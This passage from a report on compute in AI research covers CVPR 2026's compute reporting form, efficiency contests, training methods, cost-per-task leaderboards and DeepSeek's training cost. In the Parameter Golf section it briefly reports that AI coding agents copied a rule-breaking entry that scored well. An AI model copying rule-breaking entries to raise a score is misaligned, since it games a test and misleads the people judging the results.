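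*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* found that language papers named their GPUs far more often in 2025 than in 2020, but few gave running times. Checklists may have caused the rise, but the arrival of large models could also explain it. Authors may mention the hardware for these models because it matters more or sounds impressive. C1 requires total GPU-hours, which most authors have not reported, whatever they ticked on the checklist.

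Part of the reason may be that authors, according to *ConfReady* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024), often fill in the checklist at the last moment. *ConfReady* presents a tool in which a language model finds the relevant passages of a finished paper and helps the authors answer each question. Twelve of 13 test users found it useful and easy to use. Such a tool saves time and could catch a missing sentence about hardware, but it can't recover GPU-hours that nobody recorded.

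### The CVPR trial

CVPR, the leading computer-vision conference, ran the most ambitious trial for its June 2026 meeting. It received 16,092 submissions, each of which had to include a Compute Reporting Form. According to AiScholar's *The IEEE/CVF Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition 2026*, the six chairs of the committee in charge included Roy Schwartz, Emma Strubell and Sasha Luccioni, three of the best-known critics of unreported compute.

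| Part of the form | What authors report | Required? | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hardware | Yes | 5 minutes, with part 5 |
| 2 | Compute for the final model and the strongest baseline, with their performance | No | 10–15 minutes |
| 3 | Total compute for development, including failed attempts | No | Not stated |
| 4 | Anonymised training logs | No | Not stated |
| 5 | Confirmation and comments | Yes | See part 1 |

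The compulsory part therefore covers the equipment but not the amount of calculation. Studies of the GPUs named in papers have the same limit. Authors with several kinds of hardware list only the main one. In the copy of the form that Lundqvist (2026) published with a workshop paper (*CVPR 2026 Compute Reporting Form*), authors with several training runs report the final model. Failed runs, which ACL Rolling Review asks for in every paper, appear only in part 3.

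Three weeks before the deadline, CVPR acknowledged that some authors wouldn't have time to gather the data. Authors still had to submit the form, but they could opt out of reporting by explaining why in the comments. Acceptable reasons included competitive considerations and company policy.

Reviewers and area chairs never saw the forms. The two pages of instructions differ on who could see them. The guidelines restrict access to the compute committee, but according to the later clarification only the program chairs can see the data. Program chairs make the final decisions on papers, so giving them access is slightly awkward if compute is to have no influence.

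Authors who completed parts 1 to 3 could compete for an "Efficient CVPR" badge or a "Compute Gold Star", and those who also submitted logs could become a "Compute Transparency Champion". The committee gave out at least the Champion award, since PolyU's *CVPR Compute Transparency Champion Award* (2026) lists Yang Chen and five co-authors as winners.

### What the forms showed

The CVPR organisers meant to compare the hardware reported on the forms with reviewers' scores and acceptance decisions. Earlier studies couldn't do this because they lacked data on rejected papers. If hardware proved to be strongly linked to scores and acceptance, the organisers thought the evidence might persuade governments to supply more compute to poorly equipped institutions.

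CVPR (2026) promised highlights at the conference and a full report afterwards, but the report does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, so the findings come from accounts of the presentation. *CVPR 2026 Recap* (mlhonk, 2026), an attendee's newsletter, says that acceptance "correlated strongly with a higher GPU count" but gives no figures. A summary of Machine Heart's *ResNet and YOLO Win Time-Tested Awards at CVPR 2026* (2026) gives averages of four GPUs per researcher and 40 gigabytes of memory per project. The memory figure is probably per GPU, since 40 gigabytes shared among four GPUs would be only ten each, less than an ordinary recent gaming card has. The average of four GPUs also matches the typical number in surveys and published papers on academic hardware.

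The word "strongly" could describe very different results. Suppose, for illustration, that CVPR accepted 22% of the less well-equipped half of submissions and 28.6% of the better-equipped half, for an average equal to its real acceptance rate of 25.3%. With about 8,000 papers in each half, the gap would be almost ten times its standard error and would look decisive on a bar chart. But the correlation between equipment and acceptance would be only 0.08, so hardware would account for about 0.6% of the variation in decisions. Applicants with few GPUs would have good reason to resent the gap, but most rejections would have other causes.

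mlhonk suggests that more GPUs help mainly by letting a team run more experiments, which raises the chance of finding something that works. That is the mechanism behind Dodge's curve, and it is plausible. The newsletter also notes that nearly all the award-winning papers involved companies. Four of the five best-paper winners and runners-up did, though the fifth came from four Chinese universities. But company teams have other advantages too, so without an adjustment for topic and type of institution, the correlation says little about what would happen if the conference gave a small lab more GPUs.

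Researchers could test the proposed explanation with the optional parts of the form, which record how much compute a team used on failed attempts. But authors chose whether to complete those parts, and teams with good records or efficient methods had the most reason to do so.

The conference is in early December 2026, and the organisers have promised to delete the link between each form and its paper six months later. This protects authors' privacy, but nobody will then be able to use the forms to check whether papers from better-equipped teams received more citations.

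It isn't clear whether the trial will continue. The closing announcement (CVPR, 2026) covers the paper, demonstration and art prizes but not the compute awards. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* open with a summary of new rules and reasons for rejecting papers without review. The summary doesn't mention compute reporting, but it does require a statement on the use of language models, and papers without one will be rejected outright.

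### Burden, bad numbers and missing consequences

Authors object to reporting rules because they take time. At five minutes a form, CVPR's compulsory parts took roughly 1,300 hours across 16,092 submissions, and the total would have been 4,000 to 5,400 hours if everyone had also completed part 2. But even the full form takes at most about 20 minutes, which is very little compared with the months that go into a paper. Keeping the records is harder. A team on a managed cluster can get its GPU-hours from the scheduler's log, while a student who runs jobs on a shared desktop machine may have no log. Conferences make this worse when they announce the rule a few weeks before the deadline. Announcing it a year ahead would remove most of the difficulty.

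The reported numbers are also unreliable, as Hao and colleagues found when they checked published GPU counts with the papers' authors. ACL Rolling Review and CVPR both accept estimates, and neither has a practical way to audit thousands of them. But rough estimates can be good enough if they cover the whole project. For Olmo 3, a precise count of the final runs would miss most of the GPU-hours. An estimate of the whole project that was off by half would be much closer to the total.

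Deliberate misreporting is a bigger worry when prizes depend on the answers. CVPR's committee judged efficiency partly by compute per improvement in performance. If one paper uses 1,000 GPU-hours to gain two points over its baseline and another uses 100 to gain half a point, they use 500 and 200 GPU-hours per point, so the second counts as more efficient. Choosing a weaker baseline, and so gaining a full point, would halve the second paper's figure to 100. The form specifies the strongest baseline to prevent this, but authors decide which one that is. The training logs in part 4 are a better check, and CVPR rightly made them a condition of its transparency award.

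The most serious objection is that disclosure has no effect on acceptance. CVPR deliberately keeps the forms from reviewers, so an author who reports 100,000 GPU-hours has the same chance of acceptance as one who reports ten. The organisers did this with good reason. If reviewers could see the figures, some might mark down a paper for extravagance and others might be impressed by it, and authors would adjust their answers to suit. Hiding the forms makes the answers more accurate and so a better measure of inequality, but it also means that the form can do little to change what people build, beyond the small incentive of a badge.

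Disclosure can still matter without penalties if readers can use it. Someone choosing between two methods would want to know if one took 50 GPU-hours to tune and the other 5,000. CVPR collected such figures in a standard form, but it publishes only anonymous totals and lets authors decide whether to put their own figures in the paper. ACL Rolling Review asks for the figures in the paper itself, but it lets each team decide how to present them and accepts a justified "No" in their place. Neither conference requires every paper to include a short table of GPU-hours for the final runs and for everything before them. Such a table would give readers what they need and take about as much work as the first three parts of CVPR's form.

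## Efficiency as a subject for papers and contests

Authors gain nothing by reporting a low figure on a compute checklist. Since about 2018, however, researchers have also set up workshops, conference tracks and contests where a more efficient method counts as a result in itself.

### Workshops, tracks and shared tasks

Machine translation was an early subject for efficiency contests. From 2018 to 2022, the organisers of a yearly shared task (a contest in which every team tackles the same problem) asked for complete translation systems, ran them on the same kinds of machine, and measured their speed, size and quality. In 2021 four teams submitted 53 systems, and the results showed that a dollar's worth of computing could translate hundreds of millions of words.

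*Efficient and Equitable Natural Language Processing in the Age of Deep Learning* (Dodge, Gurevych and colleagues) records why Kenneth Heafield, one of the organisers, thought such a contest necessary. A paper on a faster method usually compares it with methods of the same type, so a new way of deleting unneeded parameters only has to beat older ways of deleting them. But engineers can combine methods by deleting some parameters, storing the rest with fewer digits, and training a small model to copy a large one. Users need to know whether a new method improves on the best combination already available, and few authors have the resources to build that combination first. A contest among systems that are already fast gives them that combination to compare against.

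The SustaiNLP workshop, on simple and efficient language processing, began at EMNLP 2020 with a contest. Systems answered the questions in SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and the organisers scored both the answers and the energy used. Across the six submissions, Alex Wang and Thomas Wolf reported efficiency gains of 20 times over a standard BERT model, with a loss of less than one point. The workshop returned in each of the next three years. These contests were good at measuring methods, but with only six submissions and four translation teams, they can't have changed many researchers' careers.

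Conference tracks reach more people. In June 2022, Dodge, Gurevych, Schwartz and Strubell brought researchers together for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars. There Schwartz described the proposal that the ACL add a permanent efficiency track to all its conferences. According to the notes, Gurevych suggested going through the ACL because he sat on its executive committee and knew whom to approach. The chairs of any one conference could still ignore the result.

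EMNLP ran an efficiency track that year, and ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system, has since made "Efficient Methods for NLP" one of its 30 standing subject areas. Authors in any area can also mark a low-compute approach as a contribution, so a summarisation paper can present its low compute use as part of what is new, though reviewers don't have to value it.

### What a fixed budget changes

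An ordinary leaderboard rewards the model m with the highest score, whatever it cost. A fixed-budget contest changes the problem to

$$\max_{m}\ \text{score}(m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{cost}(m) \le B$$

where B is the same for everyone. An equivalent version fixes the score and rewards the lowest cost. Either way, a team with a thousand GPUs can't win by submitting a longer run.

| Contest or challenge | Limit on one entry | What decides | GPU-hours per entry |
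|---|---|---|---|
| BERT on an academic budget, 2021 | 24 hours on eight 12-gigabyte GPUs | Language-understanding tests | 192 |
| Cramming, 2022 | 24 hours on one GPU | Language-understanding tests | 24 |
| BabyLM, since 2023 | 10 or 100 million words of text | Grammar, understanding and, since 2025, likeness to humans | No limit |
| NanoGPT speedrun, since 2024 | Eight H100s and a target loss | Shortest time | 0.19 (March 2026 record) |
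| Parameter Golf, 2026 | 16 megabytes, ten minutes on eight H100s | Lowest loss | 1.3 |

In the terms of Schwartz and colleagues, these budgets limit E, D or their product for the final run. They don't limit H, the number of experiments behind the entry, so a team can still make as many trial runs as it can pay for.

### BERT in a day

Google took four days to train BERT on 4 to 16 of its Cloud TPU machines. In *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget* (2021), Peter Izsak, Moshe Berchansky and Omer Levy asked how close a university group could get to matching BERT in 24 hours on one server with eight low-end GPUs. They cut the training passages to 128 tokens, dropped the second of BERT's two training tasks, and scheduled the parameter adjustments to shrink almost to zero by the end of the 24 hours. A run planned for four days but stopped after one would end while the adjustments were still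 large, before the model had settled.

They also chose the larger of BERT's two standard designs. Each step took longer, but the larger network learned enough from each one to perform better after a day of training. It was competitive with the original BERT-base, the smaller design, on the GLUE tests.

Jonas Geiping and Tom Goldstein reduced the training budget to one day on a single consumer GPU in *Cramming* (2022). They tried many published improvements to the network and found that most made little difference. A smaller network processed more text in the day but learned less from each token, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Making each step faster without shrinking the network did help, as did using better text, for instance by removing passages that compressed too easily, since these are usually repetitive. Their model came close to BERT's scores with an eighth of the GPU-hours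 of the 2021 recipe.

Both results concern a model design from 2018, and the teams chose their own budget. Neither came from a public contest, so they show what careful engineering can do, but not which method is best.

### As much text as a child hears

The BabyLM Challenge limits training text instead of training time. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) note in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, whereas developers typically train language models on a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The organisers wanted better models of how humans learn language, a cheap testing ground for new methods, and pretraining research that a university could afford.

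In the first round, in 2023, teams trained models on a supplied collection of 100 million or 10 million words, more than half of it transcribed or scripted speech. The organisers received 31 papers. The best models used LTG-BERT, a design combining several recent improvements to the transformer, and outscored Meta's Llama 2, trained on trillions of words, on the challenge's tests. Those tests measured grammar and understanding, not general knowledge, which takes far more text to learn. Many teams tried curriculum learning, in which a model is trained on easy text before hard text, as children seem to learn, but it mostly failed.

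The BabyLM contest was meant to remove the advantage of having more compute, but its rules let teams train a model on the same text any number of times. Hu, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge*, analysed 31 submissions from 17 countries and found a strong relationship between training FLOP and average score. Teams that had enough compute for hundreds of passes through the text had a large advantage. The winner, GPT-BERT, learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next one.

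For 2025 the BabyLM organisers capped the total number of words a model could read, counting repeats, at ten times the text allowance. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) then found no strong link between compute and score in the text-only tracks. This evidence is limited because the 100-million-word track had only seven models, the teams reported their own FLOP, and some figures in the smaller track look far too low for the models involved.

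The results also show how hard it is to keep improving under a fixed limit. The organisers retrained the 2024 winner under the new cap as a baseline. In the 100-million-word track, the baseline averaged up to 43.5, and the best new entry reached 39.0. In the 10-million-word track, new entries beat the baseline, with 42.3 against 37.4. One of them was a mixture of experts, like the Switch Transformer.

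In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) kept the cap on training data for the fourth round and added a track in which teams divide 100 million tokens among English, Dutch and Chinese. They considered limiting compute too but decided against it, partly because counting FLOP is harder than counting words and might discourage participation. They concede that well-funded groups can still run more trials, but point out that poorer groups can reuse the winning recipe the next year. A Chinese spin-off had 18 teams in its final stage. According to *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), one of the contest's three most successful approaches trained a compact model on a curriculum, a method that had mostly failed in English.

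### Racing to a fixed loss

Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text in the least time, using eight H100 GPUs. Keller Jordan started the public contest in 2024, building on code that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, had published for training a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Each record holder publishes their code, and the next contestant starts from it.

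METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed the history of the race. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. At $2.95 per GPU-hour, the cost of one run fell from about $18 to 56 cents.

| Where the idea came from | Combined speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold |
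| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6-fold |

The three factors multiply to roughly the total. Most of the gain therefore came from applying known ideas well, much of it early on, when contestants were catching up with published research. The record then stalled at around three minutes for half of 2025. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes the new set of improvements that brought it to 2 minutes 20 seconds. From January 2025, a third of the records relied on new inventions.

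*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, estimates that nearly all of the speedup in this race came from doing less calculation, and that everything else, including keeping the chips busier, contributed a factor of about 1.1. One large reduction came from training on less text. Jordan reports in *Modded-NanoGPT* that an early version reached the target after 2.67 billion tokens, while Karpathy's baseline needed 10 billion.

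### Sixteen megabytes

OpenAI ran its Parameter Golf contest from 18 March to 30 April 2026. The finished model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take no more than ten minutes on eight H100s. The entry with the lowest loss on held-out web text won. OpenAI's *Parameter Golf* contrasts this with the speedrun, which fixes the loss and rewards the shortest training time, and with a spin-off called the Slowrun, which limits the amount of training text.

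The score was in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to store each byte of the test text using the model's predictions. OpenAI's baseline scored about 1.22. *Learn Parameter Golf*, Segal's unofficial guide to the entries, gives the best record as 1.0576, which is about 14% lower.

The size limit made quantization, or storing parameters with fewer bits, unusually valuable. Sixteen megabytes hold 8 million parameters at 16 bits each, or 32 million at 4 bits. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* credits several strong entries to a method that rounds the parameters after training, adjusting those not yet rounded to make up for the errors. Another entry kept training the model during the test. The rules allowed this because the program scored the model on each piece of text before training on it, but the method needed careful checking.

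More than 1,000 people submitted over 2,000 entries, and the vast majority mentioned using AI coding agents. The agents let newcomers test ideas quickly. They also produced many slight variations on the leading entry, and when an entry that broke the rules got a very good score, other agents copied it. On some days OpenAI received hundreds of entries and needed its own AI tool to pick out the ones people should inspect.

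Runpod, a cloud company, donated $1 million in compute. A ten-minute run costs about $3.90 at the H100 price used earlier, so the donation could have paid for roughly 250,000 runs, or more than 100 per entry. The donation did much to open the contest to people without GPUs, but it also shows that a contest can use a lot of compute even when each entry runs for only ten minutes.

### From small budgets to large models

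At Dagstuhl, Colin Raffel offered a "sweet lesson" as an answer to Sutton's bitter one: people who look for efficient methods often find approaches that also scale better. The Muon optimizer is the best case for this. Jordan introduced it in the third speedrun record. Optimizers such as Adam, the usual choice, set the size of each parameter's adjustment separately. Muon treats a whole table of parameters at once. The proposed adjustment G is itself a table, and a few directions in it are usually much stronger than the rest. Muon evens them out, so that the model also learns from the weak ones. It could do this with a slow exact method, but repeated multiplication is enough:

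$$X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^{\top}X$$

Here X starts as G, scaled so that no direction is stronger than 1. A direction of strength 0.5 moves to 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, while one that starts at 1 stays there. Jordan's version uses a longer formula that gets roughly even strengths in fewer steps. GPUs multiply tables very quickly, so the extra work adds little time.

METR lists Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both from Chinese companies, as large models whose developers adopted Muon. Moonshot AI, which built the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, reported in 2025 that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW, a standard version of Adam. Its engineers, who used the speedrun's idea but not its code, first had to change the method by adding a term that keeps parameters small and rescaling the adjustments to parameters. For Kimi K2, they added another safeguard against unstable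 training.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) makes fine-tuning cheaper. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced it in 2021. Instead of adjusting a table of parameters W, the developer freezes it and trains two thin tables, A and B, whose product is added to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain about 66,000 numbers to train, 1/256 as many. Hu and colleagues assumed that fine-tuning changes a model in relatively few directions, so that using B and A loses little. Apple used such adapters in the 3-billion-parameter model it put on iPhones in 2024. The phone keeps one shared model and swaps in a small adapter for each task.

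Hu and colleagues worked at a large company when they introduced LoRA, and they tested it on GPT-3. Unlike ideas that large companies picked up from small-budget research, it spread mainly from industry to academics, who now use it to adapt models they could never have trained. Entrants in Parameter Golf used it to update their tiny models during the test.

In 2022 Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, published FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with the others in the passage. For a passage of 8,192 tokens, one set of comparisons fills a table with 67 million entries, about 134 megabytes at 16 bits each. A GPU's fastest memory holds only tens of megabytes, so ordinary code wrote the table to slower memory and read it back. FlashAttention computes the table in blocks small enough for the fast memory, adds each block's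 contribution to the result and then discards the block. It produces the same result with slightly more arithmetic, but runs faster because moving the data had been the slow part. Dao and colleagues reported a threefold speedup in training GPT-2.

The developers of Falcon, an open-weight model family from Abu Dhabi, trained with FlashAttention, and the standard software library PyTorch now includes it. One speedrun record came from switching to FlashAttention's third version. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* argues that such software is valuable mainly because it makes very large models practical at all, which a race between small models can't measure.

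### How far small-budget results go

Researchers can partly test whether gains in small models carry over to larger ones. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that the speedrun's methods save almost as much at 1.5 billion parameters as at 124 million. That is a twelvefold range, and leading models are hundreds of times larger than the larger of the two. Jordan expects some of the tricks not to scale. A contestant who tunes settings for one model size and one target loss may find values that work only for that size and loss.

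A two-minute speedrun can easily miss changes whose benefits grow with scale, the kind that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable. The speedrun also requires everyone to train on the same text, so nobody can win by finding better data, although data has been a large source of progress. A small-budget record is therefore a good reason to try a method at scale, as Moonshot did with Muon, but poor evidence that the method will work there.

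The objection that "efficiency" research still needs large clusters is harder to answer. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI coding agents spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps and allows few changes beyond the optimizer and its settings. In about 10,000 runs and 14,000 H200 GPU-hours, they lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. At the H100 price used earlier, the GPU time would cost about $41,000, for a 2% improvement in a run that costs a few dollars. METR notes that the public history of the speedrun includes only the ideas that worked, so nobody knows what the other records cost.

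A model can also be efficient on one measure and demanding on another. The survey that grew out of the Dagstuhl seminar, *Efficient Methods for Natural Language Processing* (2022), describes RETRO, a DeepMind model that matched the performance of models with 25 times as many parameters by looking up passages in a collection of 2 trillion tokens. But only a well-equipped organisation could easily store and search a collection of that size.

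Still, H is paid only once, and others can reuse the result. Spending $41,000 is a lot for one record but very little if a large lab can use the new settings. This leads to the complaint that the largest labs gain most. Kimi K2's final run used about 32 billion active parameters for each of 15.5 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, it would have cost about $6 million at the speed and price assumed earlier. If Muon halved the compute, it saved Moonshot another $6 million. The same method would save $86,000 on the 7-billion-parameter run. If every lab halves its compute, the ratio between the largest and smallest budgets stays the same, and companies with more to save have more reason to pay for the research. OpenAI also used Parameter Golf to find people to hire.

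For a small lab, however, efficiency often determines whether it can run an experiment at all. Tim Dettmers and colleagues showed in 2023 that LoRA, combined with 4-bit storage, let one 48-gigabyte GPU fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model. A gain that fails to carry over to trillion-parameter models is useless to Moonshot but can be very useful to a group that only wants a small model. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that matching the largest GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019, now takes three hours and $73, with many of the improvements coming from the speedrun. Cheaper hardware explains a good part of that fall, and *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that it had cut the cost about tenfold by 2024. The rest came from better text, better methods and better use of the chips, which small groups can also use.

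## Cost in leaderboards, prices and company strategy

Efficiency contests influence only the people who enter them, but every company that sells a language model has customers who pay for each use. A firm that sends a million messages a day through a model will notice a rival model that does the same job for a third of the price. This price pressure grew with reasoning models and with agents, which use tools such as a code editor to work through a task in many steps. Both use far more tokens per job than a chatbot answering one question.

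### What a task costs

Companies price their models per million tokens, with separate rates for input (what the model reads) and output (what it writes). These rates don't predict the total cost of a job well, because models need very different numbers of tokens for the same job. An agent also sends its growing history back to the model at every step, so the model reads most of the text many times. Providers cache that text and charge much less to reread it.

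Suppose an agent reads 2 million tokens during a task, 1.9 million of them from the cache, and writes 20,000. Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026) lists the prices of Muse Ember, a small model that Meta released in November: $0.10 per million tokens of new input, $0.004 for cached input and $0.50 for output. The task then costs

$$(0.1 \times 0.10) + (1.9 \times 0.004) + (0.02 \times 0.50) \approx \$0.028$$

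Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives rates of $8.00, $0.16 and $40.00 for Anthropic's strongest generally available model. The same tokens cost $1.90 at those rates.

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, also measures the cost of the tokens that models actually use. Its Intelligence Index combines nine sets of tests. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking* groups them into knowledge work, coding, science and general questions, each worth a quarter of the score. For each set, the company divides the total charge for all tokens by the number of tasks, then averages the results with the same weights as the scores. By this measure Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task and Muse Ember $0.14, a 190-fold gap. Their token prices differ by a factor of 40 to 80, so Fable 5.2 must also have used more tokens.

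A buyer who knows each model's score and cost can discard any model that another model dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The models that remain form the Pareto frontier. The table applies this rule to eight models at their highest effort setting, using figures that Artificial Analysis published in October and November 2026.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Dominated by |
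|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember (Meta) | 36 | $0.14 | none |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (Anthropic) | 36 | $0.41 | Muse Ember |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33 | $0.60 | Muse Ember, Haiku 5.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 55 | $1.27 | none |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 57 | $6.24 | none |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 44 | $6.95 | GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 58 | $10.04 | none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 65 | $26.54 | none |

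Meta's small model, Muse Ember, is on the frontier of cost and score, but its large one, Muse Wonder, isn't. Wonder scores 8 points more than Ember for 50 times the cost, while GPT-6.1 Sol scores 19 points more than Ember for nine times the cost. Between Ember and Sol, each extra point costs six cents per task. Past Sol, it costs roughly $2.40 to $3.80. A firm looking for flaws in a bank's software may have reason to pay that much, but a firm that sorts email doesn't.

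*AI Agents That Matter*, a 2024 paper that argued for controlling cost when comparing agents, adds a refinement. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) points out that a buyer can split tasks between two models at random and so reach any point on the straight line between them. If a buyer sends 34% of tasks to Fable 5.2 and the rest to Sol, the average cost is $9.86 and the average score 58.4, slightly better than Opus 5.5 on both counts. (This treats the index as if it were a simple success rate, which it only roughly is.)

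Cost per task also depends on the effort setting and the tests used. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort for $0.98 per task and 58 at maximum effort for $10.04. On the previous version of the index, the same model at maximum effort also scored 58, but cost $5.98 per task. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models only within one version of the index.

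### Leaderboards that publish cost

ARC Prize, a nonprofit foundation, tests AI systems on puzzles that are new to them and fairly easy for people. Its leaderboard plots each system's score against its cost per task, because it considers solving problems with few resources part of intelligence. The foundation also runs a yearly contest with a fixed compute budget, which ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* lists as $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

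Scores in the contest have risen very quickly. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that 1,455 teams entered in 2025 and that the best scored 24% on the second version of the test, ARC-AGI-2, at about 20 cents per task. A year later the winner scored 91.25%, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. One of the leading entries ran for twelve hours on four L4s, which are low-end data-centre GPUs. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes how it fitted a 176-billion-parameter model onto them by deleting some of the model's "experts" and storing the rest with three bits per parameter. However, Frieder started from an open-weight model in the Qwen series, and the contest's limit covers only the final run, so it leaves out the more expensive pretraining that the model's developer had already paid for.

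In ARC-AGI-3, the newest test, an agent explores small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the reverse of the usual trade-off.

| Effort setting | Standard test software | Software that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |

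Astra used fewer tokens overall when it spent more effort on each move, because it needed fewer moves. The right-hand column shows results from software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests, while the standard software keeps only the notes the model saves. Preserving the reasoning raised the score by at least 36 points and lowered the cost. The two columns therefore give very different impressions of the same model's efficiency.

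The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) evaluates agents on tasks such as repairing software. According to *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), its tables list each agent's accuracy and cost and show whether it is Pareto optimal. The accuracy comes from the agent's best run, which favours agents that had more runs because the expected best score rises with the number of runs, as in Dodge's curve.

The frontier may be of limited use to a buyer. Srinivasan (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, analysed 58,197 records from HAL and found that 27 of the 35 steps along the frontiers of seven benchmarks were too small to distinguish from chance. For example, two agents that succeed on 62 and 65 of 100 tasks could easily swap places on another 100. Reported costs were also unreliable, differing from standard token-based estimates by as much as 11.7 times. These problems are a reason to put error bars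 on both axes, but not to go back to accuracy alone, because the accuracy figures have the same noise.

### What it costs to run the tests

Evaluators have to pay to produce such figures. Running the previous version of the Intelligence Index on Opus 5.5 cost $8,708.20, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*. On the current version, Fable 5.2 processed 28.3 billion input tokens and generated 275 million output tokens. The output costs $11,000 at list price, and the input adds at least $4,500 even if every token came from the cache.

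Academic evaluations are cheaper but still out of reach for many groups. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the cost of 242 agent runs on HAL at about $46,000, or $190 each. At that rate, a student comparing ten agents on four benchmarks, with five repeats for error bars, would need 200 runs and about $38,000. That is nearly half the 2024 price of a server with four A100s, and the student would have nothing to reuse afterwards. Most academics in the 2024 survey had no budget even for renting GPUs.

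The cost of testing excludes independent critics more than developers, since a company pays only its own running costs to test its own model. ARC Prize limits its leaderboard to systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. It published Astra's results even though they cost two to five times that amount, so it evidently makes exceptions for results of wide interest. A university that wanted to check the result would have less freedom to spend that much.

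Better test design can reduce the cost of evaluating agents. In successive halving, an evaluator tries every agent on a few tasks, drops the worse half, doubles the number of tasks and repeats. With 16 agents, four rounds of 10, 20, 40 and 80 new tasks take 640 attempts, compared with 2,400 if every agent did all 150. Srinivasan found that the method could choose a suitable agent for SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, for 6.6% of the cost of testing everything. That result assumes the evaluator knows each task's cost beforehand. The method also gives only rough scores for the agents it drops early, so it suits a buyer choosing one agent better than a scientist comparing all of them.

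### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model that competed with the best American chatbots, along with a technical report that included its training cost. A month later it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. Investors concluded that leading models might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and Nvidia's shares fell 17% in a day.

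| Stage | GPU-hours on H800 chips | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| V3 training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| R1 reasoning training | 147,000 | $0.29 million |

The V3 rows add up to the widely quoted $5.6 million. The R1 figure, which DeepSeek published in a September 2025 *Nature* paper, excludes the cost of V3, the model R1 was trained from.

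The pretraining figure is believable. V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.3 million GPU-hours at the speed assumed earlier, which is close to the number DeepSeek reported.

DeepSeek's report said that the total left out earlier research and experiments on designs, methods and data, which means H is 1. If the whole project took 5.6 times the compute of the final runs, as Olmo 3 did, it would cost about $31 million. The $2 rate is also an assumed rental price, since DeepSeek owned its cluster of 2,048 H800s. At an assumed $30,000 each, those chips cost about $60 million, not counting the servers. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware to date, though that paid for many other projects too.

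Many news reports compared the $5.6 million for V3 with the more than $100 million that OpenAI's chief executive gave for GPT-4. GPT-4 had finished training 28 months earlier, and the larger figure may have included more than the final run. At the 2.8-fold yearly fall in required compute that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, $100 million would shrink to about $9 million over that time. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a similar argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), concluding that V3 was roughly on the existing trend. He has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but this calculation supports it.

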